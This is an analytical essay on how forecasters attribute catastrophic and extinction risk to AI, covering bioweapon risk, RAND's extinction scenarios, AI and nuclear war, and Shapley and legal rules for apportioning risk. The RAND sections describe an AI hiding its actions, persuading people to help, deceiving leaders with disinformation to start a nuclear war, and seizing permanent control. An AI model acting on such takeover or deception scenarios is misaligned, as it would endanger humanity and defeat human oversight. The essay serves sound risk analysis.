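*AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026) argues that nobody yet understands biology well enough to make a disease that kills everyone, but that humanity would probably learn how within a hundred years even without AI. If AI compresses a century of research into a decade, humanity would have that knowledge by 2036. AI would then add to the risk of an attack even if every AI system refused every dangerous request, because general progress in biology would be enough to supply the knowledge.

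According to the essay's forecast, the risk will fall again only once AI can shut down dangerous research everywhere, which would require AI to control science, and perhaps everything else. A short gap between the two stages would limit the biological danger but leave less time to make AI safe, so higher takeover risk would offset some of the reduction in biological risk.

On this argument, the fraction of the risk attributable to AI could be close to 100% in 2036, because the pathogen could not exist by then without AI. Over two centuries, the fraction could be much smaller. The essay concedes that 2036 with AI may be no more dangerous than 2126 without it, though people would have had far less time to prepare.

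Several commenters objected. One said that AI could speed up the management of biological research as well as the research itself. Another said that defenders who get a powerful AI first can fix weaknesses before attackers find them, as in computer security. Someone replying doubted that biology works like computer security, but guessed that some states have been able to make a world-ending pathogen for decades and have had no reason to. If so, AI would contribute by giving that ability to groups that do want to end the world, and its share of the risk would be below 100%.

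The same commenter guessed that the internet had at least quadrupled the relevant risks, which gives it an attributable fraction of at least 75%. Adding the survey's 80% for AI brings the total to at least 155%. A total above 100% need not be a mistake, because attributable fractions can overlap, as the contributions of Ord's risk factors do.

Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, were much more sceptical about the evidence. They looked for "marginal risk", the risk AI adds beyond existing tools such as the internet, which is the numerator of the attributable fraction. An early study in which students used chatbots to plan an attack had no internet-only group for comparison. Later exercises with 45 people at RAND and 100 at OpenAI included one, and neither found a statistically significant effect. Peppin and colleagues also stressed that getting information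 is only an early step in an attack, which also requires materials, equipment, practical skill and release. They concluded that the models of the time posed no immediate risk.

Their reading of the capability tests was soon out of date. *How to solve AI biosecurity* recounts that OpenAI considered its models close to "high risk" by April 2025. In May, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 had improved people's performance on tasks related to acquiring bioweapons by a factor of 2.53. Their point about the chain has held up better. Active Site's participants had AI models that did very well on written biology tests, but they got no measurable help with the core laboratory tasks.

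That is a good reason to doubt that mid-2025 chatbots accounted for 80% of the risk of a large epidemic. It is a much weaker objection to the 2026 essay, which is about what professional scientists will discover with AI rather than what beginners can copy. Trials with novices could keep showing no effect while AI made a far worse pathogen possible decades sooner.

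## RAND's studies of AI acting through war and other hazards

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a May 2025 RAND study, examines pathogens, nuclear war and deliberate heating of the climate as ways for AI to kill people. It gives no probability for any of them. Michael Vermeer, the physical scientist who proposed the study, describes it in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. RAND's 2024 assessment for the US government, by a different team, has separate chapters on AI, nuclear war and pandemics.

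### Whether AI could kill everyone

Vermeer worked with an engineer and a mathematician to try to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They set aside whether an AI would try to kill everyone and considered only whether it could. A scenario that left some survivors would not disprove the hypothesis, even if civilisation collapsed or an AI took permanent control.

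The nuclear scenario did not disprove the hypothesis, because the RAND team would still expect some people to survive the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads. There are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. This argument depends on the size of present arsenals, so it would be weaker after the AI-driven industrial boom that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe, in which states build many times more warheads.

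The team found it harder to dismiss pathogens as an extinction threat. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. But the team thinks a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone, and that an AI could spread it around the world quickly. The AI would then have to find the communities that had isolated themselves. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the team's conclusion that they could not tell whether extinction was likely by this route but could not rule it out.

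The clearest threat came from industrial gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons, less than the world's annual plastic production, could make the whole planet too hot to live on. The team called this a true extinction threat and a possible disproof of their hypothesis, but The Sociable quotes them as saying it was "unclear how AI might be instrumental" in it. A government could in principle run the factories without AI. Under the but-for test, AI is therefore least likely to count as the cause of extinction in the scenario that most clearly kills everyone.

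### What an AI would need

According to Vermeer's team, an AI could cause extinction only if it had all of the following:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as missile launchers or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep running after the people who maintain it had died

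Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly build such an AI, perhaps unintentionally. He adds that none of the scenarios could happen by accident.

These conditions describe an AI that acts on its own. A doomsday cult with an obedient AI would supply the objective, and its members could do the laboratory work. The AI would not meet at least one of the conditions, but everyone might still die. In effect, the team counts risk according to who acts, so the conditions leave out most of the risk that AI adds by helping people.

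The study can't provide AI's share of extinction risk. Vermeer notes that forecasters often put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0% and 10%, and says his team doubted that such predictions help policymakers. But the nuclear result does matter for the counting rules, because if nuclear war can't kill everyone, counting AI-triggered nuclear wars under AI instead of under nuclear war doesn't change any figure in a table of extinction risks.

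Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that the team left out what an AI could do once it was in control. It could order some people to kill others, or give a small group a made-up reason to make weapons, and it would be in no hurry. This is a good objection, because isolated survivors are a much less serious obstacle for an attacker with centuries to look for them than for one who has to win quickly.

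The counting method also affects which event is treated as the catastrophe. If an AI took permanent control in 2060 and released a virus in 2090, humanity would have lost its future thirty years before anyone fell ill. Counting by weapon would put the extinction under biology, although the existential catastrophe would have been the takeover.

### The assessment for the US government

In 2022 Congress required an assessment of global catastrophic risk. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) responded with *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, which has a chapter on each of the six threats listed in the first section. The first consequence they list for AI is that it "amplifies existing catastrophic risks", including nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. People could use AI to cause a catastrophe on purpose, or AI systems could fail in ways that are hard to detect and correct. They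 suggest, for example, that relying too much on AI could make nuclear war more likely, and that a misaligned AI could consume enough resources to worsen climate change.

Willis and colleagues separate AI's indirect contribution from its direct one in a chart of evidence quality, which has one entry for "AI's effects on existing risks" and another for unaligned AGI. But they discuss the indirect effects in both the AI chapter and the chapters on the other hazards.

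The RAND researchers do not warn readers against adding the categories, either in their summary or in their discussion of how hazards interact. They give few figures that could be added, because they avoid relying on probabilities. They argue that the evidence on many of the threats is too sparse, and that the threats arise from such different processes that comparing them by probability would hide more than it showed. They call the likelihood of an AI catastrophe deeply uncertain, and they report published estimates for nuclear war this century that range from negligible to more than 80%. Anyone who combined those estimates with an AI figure from elsewhere would have to devise their own way to account for the overlap between the two risks.

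Even without numbers, the chapter divisions affect the advice. In a table of countermeasures, Willis and colleagues mark response and recovery as "not applicable" to AI because the possible pathways and outcomes are so uncertain. They list stockpiles of food and medical supplies under nuclear war, and faster development of medical countermeasures under pandemics. These would help just as much if AI had caused the war or the pandemic, but an official who read only the AI column would miss them. In a table of trends, they attribute the rise in nuclear risk to the spread of nuclear weapons and to tension between nuclear powers. They leave AI's effect on nuclear war out of that row, although it is part of their main finding about AI.

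Their examples of interactions include a pandemic that leads to war and a comet impact that triggers a supervolcano. Vermeer's team describes a slower sequence, in which people survive an attack but are too few and too weak to survive the next natural disaster. If an AI-made plague left humanity in that condition for a thousand years, the survivors would have about a 6.5% chance of facing a supereruption, based on Willis and colleagues' estimate of 0.0067% a year. If the eruption killed them, counting by weapon would attribute the extinction to the volcano. The but-for test would also count the plague as a cause, unless the test had a time limit like the one-year limit in the tournament's nuclear rule.

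The two RAND teams disagree about whether nuclear war could cause extinction. Willis and colleagues write that it could, through severe ecological damage, while Vermeer thinks it most likely would not. Cribb (2026), in *Human extinction 'now possible' doctors warn*, reports that a commission of the medical journal *The Lancet* took the more pessimistic view in October 2026, naming nuclear war and malicious use of AI as two threats that could end humanity before 2100. A nuclear war that someone started by using AI to trick a government would belong to both categories. If the commission is right, the category chosen for such a war matters even in estimates that count only extinction.

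An alternative to listing AI as a separate risk is to treat it as something that changes the speed, scale and interaction of existing risks, as the Federation of American Scientists' *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk* (2026) does. The federation's longer report, *Converging Risks* (2026), uses a three-part model of threat, vulnerability and consequence. AI could affect a pandemic through any of the three. For example, it might help someone make the virus, or help criminals shut down hospital computers during a natural outbreak. A forecaster who asked only whether AI had designed the virus would miss the attack on the hospitals.

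### Three kinds of AI-driven war

An AI could start a war that the people in charge don't want by breaking into the systems that control nuclear weapons or by deceiving the leaders who control them. The Sociable reports that Vermeer's team distinguished "soft" disinformation, such as messages that persuade leaders a strike is necessary, from "hard" disinformation, such as false technical data. Deception makes the actor rule hard to apply because the leaders give the order, but the AI decided that there should be a war.

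A war could also escalate because of faulty AI advice or a false alarm, without any AI intending it. *Military Artificial Intelligence as Contributor* describes six ways AI used in, around or against nuclear weapons and their command systems could make escalation more likely. The size of this risk depends partly on how far governments integrate AI into those systems. In *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape*, Wehsener, Walker and colleagues (2022) asked Metaculus's professional forecasters whether the United States and China would make neural networks an essential part of nuclear command and control by 2028. Their median estimates were 20% for the United States and 15% for China.

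Those figures cover only cases the public learns about by 2038, so they understate the chance that it happens. One forecaster gave a 60% chance that the United States would do it and a 35% chance that the public would then find out, for a combined 21%. For China, the same forecaster's estimates were 70% and 15%, for a combined 10.5%. The forecasters mostly expected limited uses, such as cleaning up noisy signals and planning missile trajectories, perhaps with conventional systems checking the results. Wehsener and colleagues did not ask how much any of this would change the chance of nuclear war.

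Finally, countries could fight over the lead in AI. One state might bomb a rival's data centres because it fears that the rival will soon have an unbeatable AI, and the rival might respond with nuclear weapons. In this case, no AI system would have made a decision or given bad advice. *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse* lists both competition over AGI and nuclear war provoked by AI monitoring under "war". Because the first is a conflict over AI and the second is an error by AI, a safeguard against one might do nothing to prevent the other.

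The but-for test gives different results for these wars depending on whether the forecaster imagines switching off a particular AI system or imagines a world without advanced AI.

| Cause of the nuclear war | By weapon | By actor | With the AI system switched off | In a world without advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI launches weapons against human wishes | Nuclear | AI | No war | No war |
| Leaders act on a false AI warning | Nuclear | States | Probably no war | Probably no war |
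| States fight over the lead in AI | Nuclear | States | War anyway | Perhaps no war |

The last answer is only "perhaps" because two states that hostile to each other might have fought over something else. This case is also the closest to Ord's treatment of great-power war as a risk factor.

A distinction in the 2022 forecasts could help separate the cases. Wehsener and colleagues call a nuclear strike deliberate only if the attacking nation decides on it using accurate information. That definition could include a strike over the lead in AI, but it would exclude a strike made after a false AI warning or launched by an AI on its own. The distinction would still group AI's errors with mistakes by radar operators and ordinary software.

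### What recent nuclear forecasts include

In the largest recent survey, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) defined the outcome by the weapon used. They asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people by 2045. The experts' median was 5% and the superforecasters' was 1%, according to PR Newswire's *Will Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*. The threshold of 10 million deaths is about one-eightieth of the tournament's.

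All three kinds of AI-driven war would count towards these figures if enough people died. None of the survey's headline forecasts isolates AI's effect, so the 5% could include a large contribution from AI or almost none. The survey does divide the risk by adversary, but AI could contribute to a war between any of them. A summary, also titled *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, gives a 26% chance that the most dangerous set of adversaries would be responsible if a nuclear catastrophe occurred.

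In the survey question closest to the false-alarm case, respondents estimated the effect of "failsafe reviews", in which nuclear states look for ways that an accidental launch could happen and fix them. The experts thought these reviews would cut the risk of a nuclear catastrophe by 20%, and the superforecasters thought 10%. A review that prevents only accidents can't remove more risk than accidents cause. Taken at face value, the experts' answers imply that accidents account for at least 1 percentage point of their 5% estimate.

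Suppose accidents account for 1 point, AI has a 60% chance of entering nuclear command systems, and its presence would double the risk of an accident. The risk from accidents without AI would then be 0.625 points, and AI would add the other 0.375, or 7.5% of the experts' total. The doubling is invented, but the example suggests that false alarms alone would make AI responsible for most nuclear risk only if accidents were a much larger part of that risk or AI made them many times more likely. The example leaves out wars that an AI starts on purpose and wars over the lead in AI.

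A later article, described in a Harvard Kennedy School event listing, reports the same expert median of 5% for the same threshold and date. It probably uses the same survey, so it is not independent confirmation. Its respondents also judged how particular geopolitical developments would change the risk. This method is suitable for measuring AI's effect, but the headline result doesn't include a separate figure for AI either.

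Better questions might still produce very different answers. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that numerical estimates of nuclear escalation are extraordinarily uncertain. It cites eight forecasters with excellent records who, in March 2022, estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon detonated over London in the following month. The highest estimate was four million times the lowest.

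When forecasters disagree that much, comparing one group's forecast with AI to another group's forecast without it is useless. It would be better to ask each forecaster for both forecasts. Two people who put the risk of nuclear war at 5% and 0.01% might both think that AI raises it by a quarter, which gives the same attributable fraction of 20%. To include wars over the lead in AI, forecasters would have to imagine a world in which nobody was racing to build it, which is much harder than imagining missiles with no AI in their command systems.

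## One set of numbers under different counting rules

The seven cases measure different things, so averaging their figures for AI would be meaningless. A case that covers two sources has two rows in the table.

| Case | Outcome | Period | What counts as AI | Can one event count twice? | Separate total? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord's table | Existential catastrophe | 100 years | "Unaligned AI", not defined | No, but there is no rule for mixed cases | Yes |
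| Tournament | Over 10% of humanity dead within five years, or fewer than 5,000 people left | To 2030, 2050 and 2100 | AI is a proximate cause (probably) | Yes | Yes |
| Metaculus | Population falls by at least 10% within five years | To 2100 | Results "principally" from AI | No, but the shares total 132% | Yes |
| AI Impacts survey | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | No limit, or 100 years | Any AI advance, or only loss of control | Yes, as one question contains the other | No |
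| MIT and Queensland survey | A million deaths, $100 billion in losses or similar harm | Five years | 24 kinds of AI risk | Yes | No |
| Essay on loss of control | Existential catastrophe | To 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | Loss of control and all other routes | No, mixed cases go under loss of control | For AI only |
| Christiano | Irreversible failure | Ten years after powerful AI | Nearly everything that goes wrong in that time | Yes | For AI only |
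| Biological risk survey | Epidemic with over 100,000 deaths | 2028 | The rise in risk if AI gains a skill | Only one hazard | For that hazard only |
| RAND extinction study | Extinction | No limit | AI acting on its own | No probabilities | No |
| RAND government assessment | Global catastrophe | Varies | Misuse, failures and effects on other hazards | Yes | No |

Only Ord, the tournament and Metaculus give both a figure for AI and a separate total for all causes, and even these may be inconsistent. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* (XPT is the tournament's abbreviation) reports that nuclear experts gave a median of 8% for a nuclear catastrophe by 2100. The AI experts gave 12% for AI. Those two figures add up to 20%, which is already the median total from experts in all fields, and the biological experts' figures that Williams reports imply about another 3% for engineered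 pathogens. The sum could exceed the total because of double-counting, or because specialists worry most about their own subject.

Allowing categories to overlap can also change the estimates themselves. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* argues that estimates become more consistent when every kind of AI catastrophe has to fit into one total. In 2022, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated the risk from power-seeking AI in isolation at more than 10%. The essay's model gives the same threat less than 5%, even though the model assumes that AGI arrives. This is a decent argument for exclusive categories, but if the Metaculus figures behind the total are too low, the estimate for every category will be too low as well.

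In a newer survey, conducted in May and June 2026, a panel of AI experts estimated the chance of a catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity, first from AI and then from any cause. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* divides each person's AI figure by that person's own total, which avoids dividing one group's median by another's. For the period to 2100, the median expert attributes 67% of the risk to AI if AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work by 2030, and about 30% if AI is still only a capable assistant by then.

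The experts' written explanations suggest that they did not all use the same counting rule. Some who attributed a high share of the risk to AI argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a catastrophe without AI is hard to imagine. Those who attributed a low share to AI treated the main dangers outside it as large risks in their own right. The institute's article could support either rule, since it describes the outcome as "directly caused by AI" in one place and "AI-related" in others.

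### Moving entries in Ord's table

The entries in Ord's table add up to 19.0 percentage points. Unaligned AI accounts for 10 of them, and engineered pandemics and the two residual categories for 8.7. If a fraction $f$ of those 8.7 points depends on AI, AI's share of the sum is

$$\frac{10 + 8.67f}{18.99}.$$

The next table shows the result when $f$ is zero, a half and one. It also makes the same change to the superforecasters' figures for 2100. The tournament had no residual category, so the table uses the difference between the total and the sum of the listed causes, assuming that no catastrophe is counted under two causes.

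| Part of engineered pandemics and residual risk that depends on AI | Ord, existential catastrophe | Superforecasters, catastrophe | Superforecasters, extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 24% | 38% |
| Half | 75% | 34% | 65% |
| All | 98% | 44% | 92% |

The middle row illustrates the case where half of these risks depend on AI. Nobody has shown this, and the only reason to use half is that it lies midway between none and all.

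Most of the increase in Ord's table comes from the residual categories. Moving half of engineered pandemics adds 9 percentage points to AI's share, while moving half of the residual risk adds 14. For extinction in the tournament, almost all of the increase comes from residual risk. So the counting rule matters most for the dangers that forecasters have described in the least detail. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* notes that none of Ord's policy recommendations are aimed specifically at the dangers in his "other anthropogenic" category, which makes it even harder to tell how much AI contributes to them.

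Counting all nuclear war as AI risk would add another 44 percentage points to AI's share of the superforecasters' estimate of catastrophic risk, but hardly anything to its share in Ord's table.

The choice of denominator also matters more as entries move. Divided by Ord's reported total of 16.7%, AI's shares would be 60%, 86% and 112%. The impossible 112% appears only because his entries add up to more than his total. Dividing by the sum of the entries avoids this problem, so it is the better method when entries are moved.

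Counting by weapon moves risk from AI to other entries. If half of Ord's AI catastrophes involved a pathogen or some other weapon with its own entry, AI would keep 5 of the 19 points, or 26%. (A takeover that kills nobody has no weapon, so it would stay under AI.) Between the extreme counting rules, AI's share ranges from 26% to 98%, a wider range than Ord's factor-of-3 uncertainty about AI produces. Forecasters can remove this source of variation by stating which counting rule they use.

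### The interaction between AI and biotechnology

Moving an entry from one cause's total to another's assigns each catastrophe to a single cause, whereas an interaction term measures how much of the risk depends on both causes together. Calculating that term requires estimates of the risk with both causes, with each one alone, and with neither. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey of biological risk can supply two of these four estimates. Experts put the annual chance of an epidemic at 0.3% with no assumption about AI, and at 1.5% if AI matched the best virologists.

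| Annual risk of an epidemic | Without the AI skill | With the AI skill |
|---|---|---|
| Without biotechnology | 0% | 0% |
| With biotechnology | 0.3% | 1.5% |

The zeros are assumptions, and they are reasonable only if "biotechnology" includes every technique for growing and storing pathogens, since otherwise someone could start an epidemic with a stolen sample. The 0.3% is approximate because it allows for the chance that AI gains the skill.

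Let $R_{AB}$ be the risk with both causes, $R_A$ the risk with AI alone, $R_B$ the risk with biotechnology alone, and $R_0$ the risk with neither. The interaction term is

$$R_{AB} - R_A - R_B + R_0 = 1.5 - 0 - 0.3 + 0 = 1.2 \text{ percentage points}.$$

Biotechnology would produce 0.3 points of the risk without AI, and the other 1.2 points exist only when both causes are present. Counting by weapon assigns all 1.2 points to biotechnology, while the but-for test counts them in full under both AI and biotechnology, because removing either cause would remove them.

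A Shapley value divides jointly caused risk among its causes. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised the method in 1953 to divide winnings among cooperating players. Each cause's share is the amount it adds when the causes are introduced one at a time, averaged over every possible order. With two causes, that is the average of what a cause adds when it comes first and what it adds when it comes second.

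| Order | AI adds | Biotechnology adds |
|---|---|---|
| AI first | 0 − 0 = 0 | 1.5 − 0 = 1.5 |
| Biotechnology first | 1.5 − 0.3 = 1.2 | 0.3 − 0 = 0.3 |
| **Average** | **0.6** | **0.9** |

Dividing each average by 1.5 gives 40% for AI and 60% for biotechnology.

| Rule | AI | Biotechnology | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| By weapon | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| But-for | 1.2 / 1.5 = 80% | 1.5 / 1.5 = 100% | 180% |
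| Shapley | 0.6 / 1.5 = 40% | 0.9 / 1.5 = 60% | 100% |

The choice of rule changes these numbers more than better inputs would. If experts gave the skill a 10% chance, the risk without it would be 0.17% rather than 0.3%, which raises AI's Shapley share only from 40% to 44%. Using the medians from Righetti's simulations gives a share of 43%.

Interaction terms can also be negative, as with competing risks. Two independent risks of 60% and 50% combine to 80%. The interaction is 80 − 60 − 50 + 0 = −30 points, because in 30% of futures both catastrophes would happen and preventing only one would not be enough. Removing the larger risk lowers the total by 30 points, and removing the smaller lowers it by 20. The but-for shares are therefore 37.5% and 25% of the total, which add up to only 62.5%.

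### Why shares can properly exceed 100%

Sums like 180% are familiar in epidemiology. Kenneth Rothman explained them in his 1976 paper *Causes*. In his model, a disease occurs when a set of component causes is complete. No component is enough by itself, and the same disease can have several different sets. Removing any one component from a set prevents every case that the set would have produced.

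For example, children with the inherited condition phenylketonuria cannot properly break down phenylalanine, which is in most protein, so they suffer brain damage on an ordinary diet. The damage requires both the faulty gene and phenylalanine in the diet, so it is correct to attribute all of it to the gene and also all of it to the diet. Doctors can prevent the damage by changing the diet, even though the disease is called "genetic".

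The same counting applies to the epidemics. The survey's figures imply that, in a world with the AI skill, trained people would make the pathogen in 20 of every 100 epidemics, using laboratory equipment but not needing AI. Untrained people would make it in the other 80 and would need both the equipment and AI. Equipment is therefore a component of all 100 epidemics, AI of 80, untrained attackers of 80 and trained attackers of 20. These shares add up to 280% because each epidemic counts once for every component it needed. Adding electricity, which all 100 also needed, would bring the sum to 380%.

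It is a mistake to read such a sum as the total risk. Removing AI would lower the annual risk by 1.2 percentage points, and removing biotechnology would lower it by 1.5. Adding these figures gives 2.7%, but the experts' forecast is 1.5%. Dividing both but-for shares by 1.8 so that they total 100% wouldn't fix the problem, because AI would get 44%, which is neither the share of the risk that removing AI would eliminate nor its Shapley share.

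### The case for and against Shapley values

Shapley proved that his rule is the only one with the following four properties. The shares add up to the total. Two causes that always contribute equally get equal shares. A cause that never adds anything gets nothing. When two hazards are combined, each cause's share for the combination is the sum of its shares for the separate hazards.

These properties are attractive for a table of risks. A forecaster could enter 0.6 points under AI and 0.9 under biotechnology, and a reader could add the column without counting anything twice. The rule also averages over every order, so the order of the list doesn't affect the result, unlike in Critch and Tsimerman's taxonomy.

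It still depends on which causes are on the list. Suppose the attackers count as a third cause, and that without them there would be no risk. AI now adds 1.2 points only when it comes last, which happens in two of the six possible orders. Its average is

$$\frac{2 \times 1.2}{6} = 0.4 \text{ points},$$

or 27% of the risk, instead of 40%. Nothing about AI has changed. Somebody could lower its share further by dividing biotechnology into DNA synthesis and gene editing, provided that an attack required both. The but-for share stays at 80% throughout.

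If AI poses no risk without biotechnology, its Shapley share of the two-cause risk is also limited to 50%, because it is always half of AI's but-for share. A technology that turned a one-in-a-million danger into a near certainty would still be assigned no more than half the risk, which is hard to defend to anyone deciding whether to build it.

The rule also needs many forecasts. Two causes require four, and each additional cause doubles the number. A full calculation for the 11 entries in Ord's table would need forecasts for 2,048 worlds, including one with asteroids and unaligned AI but no nuclear weapons, pandemics or climate change. Even in the small example, the survey provides only two of the four forecasts. Wagner (2024), in *Causal AI*, an essay on how courts and computers establish causes, warns that people build causal models from their own knowledge and guesses, and that a deficient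 model gives wrong conclusions even with clean data. The same warning applies to a Shapley value calculated from two forecasts and two guessed zeros.

The most basic objection to the Shapley value is that players who earned money together can reasonably ask for equal treatment, but AI and biotechnology have no claim to it. A forecaster who publishes a Shapley value should also publish the underlying forecasts, so that readers who need another rule can apply it.

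### Borrowing rules from the law

The tournament's rule for nuclear weapons uses the legal term "proximate cause", and courts have long had to decide which causes are too remote to matter. According to Wagner, a court first applies the but-for test to the defendant's conduct, then decides whether the harm falls within the scope of the risk that the conduct created. Only the second step concerns proximate cause, and Wagner says it involves a normative judgement, not a factual one. He quotes a textbook's view that proximate cause "is not about causation at all".

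The tournament's definition combines the two steps by using a but-for test and a one-year limit. The limit is a judgment about which contributions should count, so no experiment could show that one year is right for AI.

Another legal-style rule counts human decisions instead of months. *On Defining “Killer AI”* (Summers and Coronado, 2023) proposes a test for when an AI system with no physical body is "directly responsible" for harm. The test counts the "reactions" needed after the system produces its output, meaning separate steps that each require an outside decision. The system is responsible under the test if the number is below a threshold, which rises with the severity of the harm across four levels, from injuring a few people to killing many.

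Their example is an AI that researchers repurposed to look for toxic chemicals, which produced 40,000 possible chemical weapons in six hours. Two reactions, making a weapon and using it, would have to follow before anyone died. Hiring chemists and buying ingredients are part of making the weapon, so they don't count separately. By the same method, an AI-designed virus also needs two reactions, however long the attackers store it. A nuclear war after a false AI warning might need only one, the leader's order to launch. A war over the lead in AI has no count because no AI system's output set it off.

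But the sliding threshold can, oddly, change whether an AI is responsible without any change in what the AI or the attackers did. Suppose two reactions are enough to clear an AI when a few people die, but not when many do. The attackers are responsible either way, but the AI is responsible only if the virus spreads well. In a table of existential risks, every event is at the highest level of severity, so the rule would attribute as much to AI as its threshold ever allows. Summers and Coronado give no numbers for the thresholds, which they would leave to a group of developers, academics and legislators. They also sum up proximate cause with the words "but for", merging the two steps that Wagner keeps separate.

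The best argument for such rules is that people can apply them. A panel can decide whether an AI system contributed in the past year, or how many decisions came afterwards, much more easily than it can estimate the risk in a world without AI. The rules also exclude absurdly distant causes, which the plain but-for test counts.

Legal rules on causation are less suited to forecasting. Wagner distinguishes the backward-looking question of whether an act caused a particular harm from the forward-looking question of how likely acts of a certain type are to cause harm of a certain type. Courts mostly answer the first, using evidence about an event that has already happened. Forecasters estimating existential risk have to answer the second. A legal rule can clarify what they should count, but it can't give them the probability of each kind of event.

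### Subtracting the harm that AI prevents

AI can also reduce risks, and Ord's formula for risk factors takes this into account. AI's gross share counts only the risk it adds, while its net share subtracts the risk it removes. If $R$ is the risk in the world with AI, $a$ is what AI adds and $r$ is what it removes, then

$$\text{gross share} = \frac{a}{R}, \qquad \text{net share} = \frac{a - r}{R}.$$

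The superforecasters gave a 1% chance that natural pathogens would cause a global catastrophe by 2100. Suppose that AI adds 0.1 percentage points to this, because criminals use it to disable hospitals during an outbreak, and removes 0.4 through faster vaccines. Both numbers are invented. Without AI the risk would be 1 − 0.1 + 0.4 = 1.3%. AI's gross share of the risk is 10%, and its net share is

$$\frac{0.1 - 0.4}{1} = -30\%.$$

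A negative share means that the risk would be higher without AI. It offsets AI's contribution to other hazards only when the hazards are added together. If AI's only indirect effects were on natural pandemics, its gross share of the superforecasters' total risk would be (2.13 + 0.1) / 9.05, or 25%, and its net share would be (2.13 + 0.1 − 0.4) / 9.05, or 20%.

Negative shares are awkward to compare because they have no lower limit. If AI cut a risk from 1% to 0.1%, its net share of the remaining risk would be −900%. For protective causes, epidemiologists use the prevented fraction, which divides the reduction in risk by the risk without the cause and so can never exceed 100%. In the pandemic example, it is 0.3 / 1.3, or 23%.

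A but-for test can give either a gross or a net share. Asking whether each catastrophe would have happened without AI gives the gross share, because disasters that AI prevented are not counted. Comparing the total risk in worlds with and without AI gives the net share. The 80% from the biological risk survey is therefore net, provided that the experts allowed for better defences. If AI prevented 0.2 of the 0.3 percentage points of risk that would exist without it, it must have added 1.4 points to bring the total to 1.5%, so its gross share is 93%.

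One of the tournament's teams, in a document quoted by Hadshar, expected that mass-producing vaccines would take time and that defences against small drones would lag several years behind the drones. If such delays are typical, AI's net share will be highest soon after each new capability arrives and will then fall, while its gross share could stay high.

The 2026 expert panel's forecasts give a rough estimate of the net effect of faster AI progress. If progress is slow, the experts give a median of 2% for an AI catastrophe by 2100 and attribute about 30% of the total risk to AI, which implies a total of about 7%. If progress is rapid, the median total is 15%. Rapid progress therefore adds about 8 of the 15 percentage points, or a little over half, including the effect of any pandemics and wars it causes or prevents.

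The risk left over for other causes is about 5% with both fast and slow AI. Either the experts expect AI to have little effect on other hazards, or they expect its benefits there to offset whatever harm they did not already count as AI risk. The figures are calculated from medians that may come from different people, so they can't show which explanation is right. The comparison is also between fast and slow AI, not between AI and no AI, so it would not show any harm or benefit that occurs in both cases.

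### Which rule answers which question

Someone who wants to know the total risk doesn't need to divide it into categories. If the total has to come from adding categories, Shapley values work, as does any other rule that counts each catastrophe once. Gross but-for figures don't, because they can count the same catastrophe in more than one category.

The but-for figures are the right ones for deciding what to prevent. Suppose that blocking dangerous requests to AI models would remove the whole 1.2 percentage points of biological risk for $120 million a year, or $100 million a point. A funder who used AI's Shapley value of 0.6 would calculate $200 million a point and might instead choose a programme that costs $150 million a point, which would reduce risk less for the same money.

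The funder has to recalculate after each purchase. Once the AI help is blocked, even perfect control of laboratory equipment and DNA orders would remove only the remaining 0.3 points. If the funder had bought the perfect controls first, those controls would have removed all 1.5 points, and blocking the AI help would remove nothing more. The same numbers appear in the Shapley table, but the funder needs the one for the actual order of purchase, not the average.

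Whether to use gross or net figures depends on which uses of AI a policy would remove or delay. Delaying all advanced AI would also delay the vaccines it might help develop, so the net figure applies. A filter that refuses requests for help with pathogens might leave nearly all protective uses in place. Its value is the part of the gross risk that it blocks, minus the value of any legitimate research it hinders.

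Assigning responsibility requires a rule about actors or proximate causes, and under such a rule the shares need not add up to 100%. In many legal systems, a court can hold several defendants each liable for the whole of one loss, although the victim can collect the money only once. A Shapley value might be a sensible way to divide the payment among them afterwards. But an AI system can't pay damages, so a finding that "AI" was responsible for a catastrophe would still leave open which people or organisations were responsible. Summers and Coronado ask whether responsibility for safety lies with the legislators, the organisation that deployed the system, its developers, its users or some combination of them, but their rule for counting reactions doesn't settle this.
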